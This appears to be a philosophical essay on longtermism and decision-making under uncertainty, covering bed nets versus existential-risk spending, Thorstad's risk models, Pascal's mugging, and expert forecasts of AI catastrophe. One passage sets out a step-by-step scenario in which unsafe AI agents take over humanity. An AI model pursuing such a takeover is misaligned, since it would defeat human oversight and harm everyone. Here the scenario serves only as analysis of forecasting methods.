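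Mogensen takes the argument further by comparing nets from the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. In 2013 Make-A-Wish helped Miles Scott, who had been treated for leukaemia, spend a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The event cost the city about $105,000, which donors covered. At GiveWell's estimate of just under $4,500 per child saved, the same money spent on nets would have saved about 23 children.

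Now suppose the committee's estimates of the difference in indirect effects range from 1,000 lives in favour of Make-A-Wish to 1,000 in favour of nets. The total advantage of nets then ranges from −977 to +1,023 lives. Maximality therefore permits a donor who cares only about doing the most good to give to Make-A-Wish instead of buying nets. Mogensen doesn't recommend this. He concludes that nobody yet has a convincing decision theory that takes the long term into account, reflects how uncertain people are, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

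Like Greaves and MacAskill, Masrani and Chugg face this problem, because they also want to say that nets are a good use of money. They could refuse to count any effect that lacks a good explanation. That would exclude the chance of saving another Hitler, but not effects such as lower birth rates, because demographers have explanations of why birth rates often fall after fewer children die. An explanationist who counts the deaths that nets prevent can't ignore the change in births merely because it is harder to estimate.

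### Unawareness

A donor may also fail to think of some consequences. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and it affects the committee too, since its members can disagree only about possibilities someone has raised. Robust satisficing might help if options that work in many known scenarios also tend to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention that argument but aren't sure they accept it.

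*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who knows that there are things she hasn't thought of. She guesses how likely an action is to lead to a discovery that overturns her current beliefs, and how valuable such a discovery would be. Leaving aside what she might do later, the action's value is

q × v* + (1 − q) × the expected value of the known outcomes

where q is the probability of the discovery and v* is its value. Suppose that q is 0.1 and v* is 10 lives. If the known outcomes are worth 3 lives, the action is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so the possibility of a surprise makes it more attractive. If they are worth 20 lives, the action is worth only 19. Surprises therefore appeal to her only when the possibilities she knows about are poor.

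The model clearly explains why someone might explore, and it fits the critics' advice to create new options. But to use it, she needs estimates of both q and v*. The history of a field may give her a rough idea of q, but v* is as hard to estimate as the value of a catch-all hypothesis.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) draws a more radical conclusion. DiGiovanni argues that ordinary expected values don't suit someone who can't conceive of many relevant futures, and that nobody's intuitions about the overall effects of an action are precise enough to make up for this. He proposes a broader kind of expected value that allows for this unawareness. But he thinks people can't use it to rank their options, so those who want to do the most good for everyone should suspend judgement about which option is better.

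Shivani has no good reason to assume that the unknown effects cancel out. If she discovered a new way for a grant to backfire, she would probably suspect that there were others, and she couldn't expect equally many unknown benefits to balance them exactly. DiGiovanni's argument also attacks her reason for her original choice. Without that reason, she can't justify the choice by replying that if he is right, no option is worse than another, so she loses nothing by acting as if he is wrong.

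DiGiovanni and Masrani both distrust calculations about the far future, but they disagree about the case a donor can make for bed nets. If DiGiovanni is right, someone who counts every effect on everyone, forever, can't justify nets any better than AI safety. Masrani can avoid this conclusion by denying that a donor has to count every effect. A donor may simply want to solve a problem she understands, such as children dying of malaria. Many people would find that a good reason to buy nets, but it depends on a moral view about which effects matter, and the explanationist objection to unsupported probabilities doesn't provide that view.

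## Whether the objection defeats longtermist decisions

A donor who gives weight to the far future has to estimate how much of it her money can protect. Longtermists usually multiply a small reduction in existential risk by an enormous number of future lives. But the number of future lives depends on the dangers people will face after this century, and nobody can estimate those dangers without some account of why they would rise, fall or stay the same.

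Greaves and MacAskill's early figure of 10¹⁵ future lives relied on a 1 percent chance that civilisation lasts 10 million centuries. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be about one in two million per century for humanity to have that chance. With a risk of one in a thousand per century, the chance of lasting so long would be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. So anyone who uses the figure gives some credence to a future far safer than most longtermists think the present is.

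### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model of Toby Ord's. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, that humanity has the same risk r of going extinct in each century, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

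With a risk of 20 percent, the future is worth 4 centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries:

1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
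3. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

Because the risk cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

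If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of d is worth dv/r, so a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 2 percent, but only 0.05 centuries when it is 20 percent.

Thorstad also lets later centuries become more valuable, as they might if the population grew. These are his results for removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in units of the present century's value:

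| Growth in value per century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If centuries become more valuable over time, the case for reducing existential risk gets much stronger for optimists about that risk than for pessimists, who doubt that anyone will survive to the most valuable centuries. Assuming that people can reduce the risk in every future century at once doesn't strengthen the case much for pessimists either. If the risk is 20 percent per century and value doesn't grow, cutting the risk to 18 percent in every century adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

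A longtermist can reply that 0.05 centuries is still a lot, since it comes to 500 million lives at 10 billion lives per century. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Even with a constant risk of 20 percent, saving a life would then cost $2,000, about half what it costs with bed nets. So Thorstad's model removes the astronomical advantage of longtermist spending, but some advantage may remain, depending on whether the 0.001 estimate is right.

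### The time of perils

Longtermists who think the present is very dangerous usually expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become much safer. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every century after it. If v is the value of one century, surviving this century is worth v/0.001, or 1,000 centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 10 centuries, 200 times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 20 percent in every century.

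The result also depends on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad's formula gives these values for one percentage point less risk this century:

| Centuries at 20% risk, followed by 0.1% | Value in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

Humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 dangerous centuries to reach the safe period. A longtermist therefore needs to explain why the risk should fall soon, by a large factor, and stay low. Thorstad examines three attempts.

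Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and tries to limit how much one part of it, greater unity between nations, could help. A world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5 percent of the world's population. He infers that unity could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which falls well short of what the pessimist needs.

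Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument for the time of perils in 2020. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the cause of the risk, while most pessimists blame new technology. Second, he assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, although each country would prefer to let the others pay for global safety.

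The third argument is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. People who could build a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars. Thorstad leaves aside a further argument, that advanced AI might end the danger.

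An explanationist will say that these arguments explain how risk might fall, but not why it should fall to 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent. That is a good objection, but Deutsch's view that new knowledge protects people against undiscovered dangers also implies that people should become safer, though not by how much.

Nobody has a good explanation for a constant risk of 20 percent either. It projects the present forwards indefinitely, which Popper warned against when he distinguished trends from laws. So explanationists can't use Thorstad's figure of 0.05 centuries to show that longtermists are wrong, because they have to reject it along with the figure of 10.

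### Yetter Chappell, Thorstad and the 1 percent

Bayesians don't have to choose between the two models. Someone who gives the time of perils a credence of only 1 percent, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 percent, should value one percentage point less risk this century at

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.15 centuries

That is roughly three times the value without the time of perils. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in reply to Thorstad, who had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive". Yetter Chappell says they don't need to be conclusive. If one credible model implies enormous stakes, a 1 percent credence in it is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply.

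Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). The "nontrivial probability gambit" is his name for defending an implausible claim by giving it a modest probability without offering new evidence. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any cost. The usual objection is that a god might instead punish believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. People can make up such futures endlessly, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all come true. He would give this one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

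Yetter Chappell replies in the comments that the time of carols isn't remotely as credible as the time of perils. That seems right. People want to stay alive, and they have often learned to control things that used to kill them, but nothing in human history suggests that they will want endless carols. This explanation is modest, but it distinguishes the two cases.

It doesn't support every version of the time of perils equally. According to Thorstad, the versions with the highest values require existential risk to be 10 to 20 percent now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay that low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doubts that this combination deserves a credence anywhere near 1 percent.

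Ord's estimate of natural risk helps to separate the moderate versions from the extreme ones. A later risk of 0.1 percent per century is ten times the natural risk, so people would need to bring the dangers they create down to about nine times the natural ones. They may not, but a 1 percent credence that they will is modest. If the later risk were one in a million, reducing risk by a percentage point now would be worth 10,000 centuries, and a credence of only one in 200,000 would match the 0.05 centuries from constant risk. But people would then have to be a hundred times safer than if they faced only natural risks, which means stopping asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as one another. Yetter Chappell has the stronger argument about the moderate version, which multiplies the value of reducing risk by three. For the extreme versions, which produce the astronomical numbers, the credence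 might fall faster than the stakes rise, and his arithmetic can't rule that out.

Thorstad and Yetter Chappell also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that strong claims about the future deserve tiny probabilities until someone supports them. Yetter Chappell objects that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are strong. He takes Thorstad to be confident that nobody will settle other stars within two thousand years, and he finds that confidence extreme. Neither side can treat its own starting credences as the default, so, as with the arguments about Bayesian coherence, there is no agreed way to choose between two consistent positions.

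Thorstad argues more convincingly that longtermists can't keep repeating the gambit. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that, with a future of 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety did 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If that figure depended on one further claim with a credence of 1 percent, the advantage would fall to 40 times. With two such claims, independent of each other, it would fall to 0.4, and nets would do more good per dollar. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, AI safety would keep its advantage with six such claims but not with seven. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he had already argued that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

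Thorstad and explanationists both ask for evidence behind the numbers, but when the evidence is weak, Thorstad assigns a low probability, while explanationists assign no probability at all. Yetter Chappell argues that refusing to assign a possibility any probability amounts to giving it no weight, even when we can tell that some positive figure would be better than zero. This is a serious problem for explanationists in the case of the moderate version of the time of perils, because if they ignore the possibility that people will become safer, they will value survival as though that were impossible.

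### Thornley's charge of overconfidence

Elliott Thornley argues in his reply to Masrani that the burden of proof falls on people who deny longtermism, because they make the kind of bold claims about the future that critics attribute to longtermists. In his view, they have to be almost certain that humanity will never spread to the stars, and almost certain that capable people with billions of pounds couldn't cut the risk of extinction by even 0.00001 percent.

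He uses a bet to show how extreme such confidence is. Someone who gives a probability below one in a billion to a future with 10²⁴ people should be willing to stake £1 billion against it to win £2. Few people would take that bet, even if an extra pound were worth the same to them however much money they had.

An explanationist has no credence in a future of 10²⁴ people, so he can decline the bet, but he still has to decide how to spend his money.

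Another commenter gave a better reply, which is that the size of the future matters less than the effect of our actions on it. A well-meant project might speed up a dangerous technology, make people complacent, or preserve a future that turns out to be terrible. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 10 percent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 10 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected change in risk is zero, even though she isn't almost certain of any outcome. The two chances are unlikely to match exactly, but she may be clueless about which is larger.

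Thornley's figures also leave more room for doubt than he suggests. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁴ people is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, so cutting the risk by 0.00001 percent is worth 100 million. If the project costs $5 billion, spending the same money on nets at $4,000 per life would save 1.25 million. The longtermist project does 80 times as much good if it works, so a donor who starts from Thornley's lowest figure should prefer nets if she thinks the project has less than a one-in-80 chance of working. Being 99 percent sure that an untested project will fail isn't obviously overconfident. But her preference for nets also depends on the one-in-a-billion figure, and Thornley has given a good reason to think it is too low.

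### When effects fade

Thorstad's model covers changes to the risk in our own century. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long a deliberate improvement must last to be worth more than helping people now. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on existential risk research, which would slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

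To estimate how slightly, Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise that probability by at least one percentage point. They would put in 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys 20,000, so the grant adds

0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

He considers this far too pessimistic, and notes another estimate that would imply 10⁻⁷.

Later events can cancel whatever the grant achieves. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it saved, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events occur at an average rate of λ per year, the effect has a probability of e^(−λt) of lasting at least t years, and lasts 1/λ years on average.

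Suppose people never leave the solar system and together enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Multiplying that by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 years, or about one hour, of healthy life for each year the grant's effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the public health programmes. That requires fewer than 0.000000012 cancelling events per year, which Tarsney calls "extremely demanding".

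The requirement is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so the later years count for far more. The grant then beats public health if cancelling events occur less often than about once every 7,400 years (0.000135 times a year).

Nobody knows how often cancelling events occur. One analysis that Tarsney cites found that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He therefore asks what minimum credences a reasonable person should have. He suggests at least one in a thousand that humanity settles the stars if it survives the next thousand years. If it does settle them, he suggests at least one in a thousand that cancelling events occur no more than once in a million years. If both conditions hold, the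 grant does 47 million times as much good as public health, so a combined credence of one in a million still makes the grant's expected value 47 times that of public health.

This result is robust in one way and fragile in another. The grant wins even if we are very doubtful about space settlement. But almost all of its advantage comes from a case in which the grant makes the difference and both conditions hold, and the probability of that case is

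2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks sound for people who don't mind relying on such probabilities, and remains in doubt for those who do. He also admits that setting minimum credences is "an unavoidably subjective exercise". He defends them by arguing that settling space needs only technology that looks feasible and motives we can understand. That explains why settlement could happen, which is enough for a Bayesian to give it some credence, but not why the credence should be one in a thousand.

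### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Tarsney worries about fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Expected value theory favours the gamble however small the chance, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Only a limit on how valuable an outcome can be prevents this.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009, shows how expected-value reasoning can go wrong. In a simple version, a stranger asks Shivani for $10 and promises to save a million people by magic. She thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected value of his offer is a millionth of a life, and she keeps her money. Then he raises his promise to 10¹⁸ people. If her credence stays the same, the offer is now worth a million lives, and she should pay him.

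Explanationists can easily answer that the stranger's promise deserves no weight, whatever number he names, because he has no good explanation of how he could keep it. A Bayesian can say that Shivani's credence should fall at least as fast as the promise grows, since a claim to control the fate of a trillion times as many people is far harder to believe. On either view, she should keep her $10, but only the Bayesian has to justify the rate at which her credence falls. This is the best case for the explanationist rule, but following the rule also means ignoring poorly explained warnings that deserve some attention, such as the engineer's suspicion about the bridge.

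Some people would ignore any probability below a threshold. As Thorstad recounts, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The chance that Tarsney's grant makes a difference, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, is above Monton's threshold, but the probability falls below it once we also require the two conditions that provide most of the grant's value.

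Greaves and MacAskill reply that society as a whole doesn't face such tiny probabilities. They think spending $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe from AI. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, although the risk of dying on it is only about one in a million. This comparison counts against ignoring every probability below a fixed threshold. Such a threshold also makes the verdict depend on how the spending is divided. By Borel's standard, the $1 billion programme is worth considering, but a $10 million grant towards it, with a one-in-10-million chance, is not, so a hundred donors could each refuse to fund a share of a programme they would gladly have funded together.

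The explanationist objects to unsupported probabilities, not to small ones. Good records support estimates of the risk of driving, so the comparison with driving doesn't answer the objection.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, appeals to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that both a very high and a very low credence in humanity surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. If he is right, the paper argues, longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. But the probability that humanity survives that long is different from the probability that a particular donor affects whether it does. Even if humanity had a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the chance that a $10,000 donation would determine the outcome could still be tiny.

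### Three decisions compared

Consider a donor choosing between asteroid detection and Shivani's original gift, which was meant to improve a future world government. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply how large a cut in the risk of extinction each $100 buys. Shivani's gift isn't aimed at extinction, so its entry is the cut that would do as much good. If we assume one dangerous century followed by a constant lower risk, with 10 billion lives in each century, we can work out how safe the later centuries must be for each option to match nets at $4,000 per life:

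| Use of the money | Cut in risk per $100 | Later risk per century must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid tracking | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 5,000 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 in 8 million |
| Shivani's gift | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 2,500 |

Asteroid detection has the best-supported probabilities, because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact. But they have already found most of the large asteroids, so more searching would add very little safety. For the search to do as much good as nets, a donor would need to expect humanity to become hundreds of times safer than Ord's estimate of natural risk. She could expect less safety if she assumed a larger future population, but she would then have to defend that assumption. So even with good data about asteroids, a longtermist can't settle the decision without an explanation of humanity's long-term safety.

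Methods of protecting the Earth from asteroids could also create new dangers. Thorstad notes that Ord and other leading pessimists oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. Astronomers can't calculate the probability of such misuse from orbits.

Shivani's gift seems to depend less on a safe future, since a later risk of one in 2,500 would be low enough to justify it. But she made up the figure of 10⁻¹⁵, and if it were ten times too high, the later risk would have to be below one in 25,000. She has no good explanation for the effect of her gift or for the length of the future. The explanationist objection is strongest in her case, and a Bayesian who followed Thorstad would also advise her to buy nets.

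Suppose a city can spend $500 million on better ventilation in its schools and hospitals. Trials suggest that this would prevent 200,000 deaths from ordinary infections over the next few decades, at $2,500 each. It might also slow an engineered pandemic. The city should go ahead, and its officials don't need to know how likely such a pandemic is or how many people will ever live. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little against precautions like this, because their benefits to people now alive are enough to justify them.

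Longtermists and explanationists would disagree about the next $500 million. Suppose it would prevent only 20,000 ordinary deaths, at $25,000 each. A donor who counts only those deaths should now switch to nets, while a longtermist might continue because of the extra protection against extinction. To justify continuing, she would have to say how much protection the money buys, and she would again be multiplying an unsupported number by a very large one.

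High estimates of present risk weaken the appeal to future generations in Thorstad's model, but they strengthen the appeal to people now alive. If the risk of extinction this century is 20 percent, the expected number of deaths among today's 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. By Greaves and MacAskill's figure, spending $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which would save 80,000 of those lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. American government agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. If a government had reason to believe these figures, it could therefore justify paying for the work without having to count future generations, assume a time of perils or accept fanaticism.

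## Estimates of existential risk from AI and the case against using them

A government can't decide how much to spend on AI safety, even to protect people now alive, without some idea of how large the danger is. Groups of experts and forecasters have given estimates from 0.12 to 25 percent, although they were not all estimating the same thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers.

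### Judgement and multiplication

Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers existential catastrophes of every kind, was mostly his own judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead broke the path to an AI catastrophe into a series of premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used the same method with five steps:

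| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| AI matches human abilities in general | 95% |
| People build powerful AI agents before it is easy to make them safe | 65% |
| Attempts to make the most powerful agents safe fail | 20% |
| The unsafe agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product is 0.9 percent. Multiplying helps two people find where they disagree, but it doesn't make any input better supported, and modest changes to several inputs can change the result a lot. Someone who estimated the last three inputs at 40, 75 and 40 percent would get 7.4 percent, about eight times as much. The reader didn't accept the product and estimated about one in 10,000, because detailed predictions about the distant future have a bad record and the argument seemed to the reader like the thinking of a doomsday cult. This general distrust of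 such arguments lowered the estimate by a factor of about a hundred, more than any single step did.

### Asking thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent.

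The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

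AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 760 of which put the risk at 10 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates are too high.

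Other gaps in the sample may push the results down. AI Impacts thinks the latest survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the head of the surveys says that people underestimate how robust the surveys are because of misunderstandings. But when only 10 percent of the people invited respond, the views of the rest remain unknown.

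The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when people could automate every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. If rewording a question can move a forecast by 56 years, few respondents can have had a settled credence.

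### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants included experts on these subjects and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants could earn money both for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another.

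| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

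The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, as a follower of Popper should want them to. But many of their disagreements came from broader differences in worldview, which a few more years of evidence about AI may not resolve.

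### Figures from 2026

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its medians are now mainly of historical interest. The institute's newest figures come from a panel that it surveyed in May and June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimates the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate depends on how quickly AI improves before 2030:

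| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 estimates include disasters short of extinction. A disaster that killed a billion people would count in 2026 but not in 2022, so subtracting the 2022 medians from the 2026 estimates wouldn't show how opinion has changed.

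A panel of 272 experts, convened by researchers at MIT, considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included disasters much smaller than extinction, since losses of $100 billion were enough to count, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Among 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but they were probably already worried about such risks.

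In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, agreed that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same month, the leader of a safety team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance above 10 percent, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article. Hinton's two remarks are consistent if 10 percent describes how worried he is, but they are harder to reconcile if a minister treats the figure as a measurement.

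### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which she can't do unless the forecaster explains it to her. They don't object to academic forecasting of AI risk, or to private companies using the results. Their objection is closest to the most modest of Masrani and Chugg's three complaints about long-term probabilities, that nobody can justify the numbers to other people.

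Forecasters can justify a probability by using similar past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20 percent. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, noted that in 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps to estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

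One of their readers proposed a comparison with encounters between peoples with very different levels of technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. This comparison suggests what might happen if a much more capable AI had goals of its own. But it doesn't show how likely people are to build such an AI, which is a large part of what the forecaster wants to know.

A theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Attempts to model AI usually start with the number of computations a human brain performs and assume that an AI of similar ability would need about as many. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far weaker than those used for asteroids. They also point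 out that even a perfect forecast of when such an AI will arrive wouldn't tell us whether people could control it.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons tournament participants gave and found almost no quantitative models. One scenario was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

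That conclusion goes a little too far. A forecaster who has read the arguments on both sides can avoid some mistakes that a newcomer would make, even if her final number is a guess. But the narrower claim that the evidence doesn't support a particular number is hard to deny, because the medians still differed by a factor of eight after months of argument.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

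People often trust a forecaster because she has been right before, even when they can't follow her methods. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's record can't justify the same trust in estimates of existential risk.

Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports a figure below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would a judge need to be 95 percent sure that F would have the better score?

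She might use the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, or the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1 percent of events for which p is below ε = 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is

- on the log score, ∫ [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025
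- on the Brier score, ∫ (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

with both integrals running from 0 to ε. Luck affects the scores far more than this. The variance of a perfect forecaster's score on one event is 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. The judge needs

N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference in scores) ÷ (expected difference)²

Narayanan and Kapoor put N at about a hundred million for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. They get these orders of magnitude from 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, leaving out the constants. With the constants included, N is about two billion for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

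So the sums support them, and even strengthen their point, but only on an assumption that they state without discussing it. F and G forecast two different sets of events. Most of the luck that hides F's advantage comes from F having easier or harder events than G, or more fortunate ones. Forecasting contests normally give everyone the same questions. On shared events F and G have identical scores 99 percent of the time, so most of the luck cancels:

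| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, different events | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Events needed | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance of the difference, same events | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Events needed | 110,000 | 80,000 |

About 100,000 questions is still far more than anyone will ever ask. But all the useful information is in the forecasts where G gives a probability of 1 percent, and if the judge looks only at those, she needs about a thousand of them.

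Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose G assigns a probability of 1 percent to each of 300 events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1 percent were right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. In practice none will happen, and the judge will have good grounds for thinking that G exaggerates. In this example, 300 forecasts are enough to detect the error, although Narayanan and Kapoor write that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

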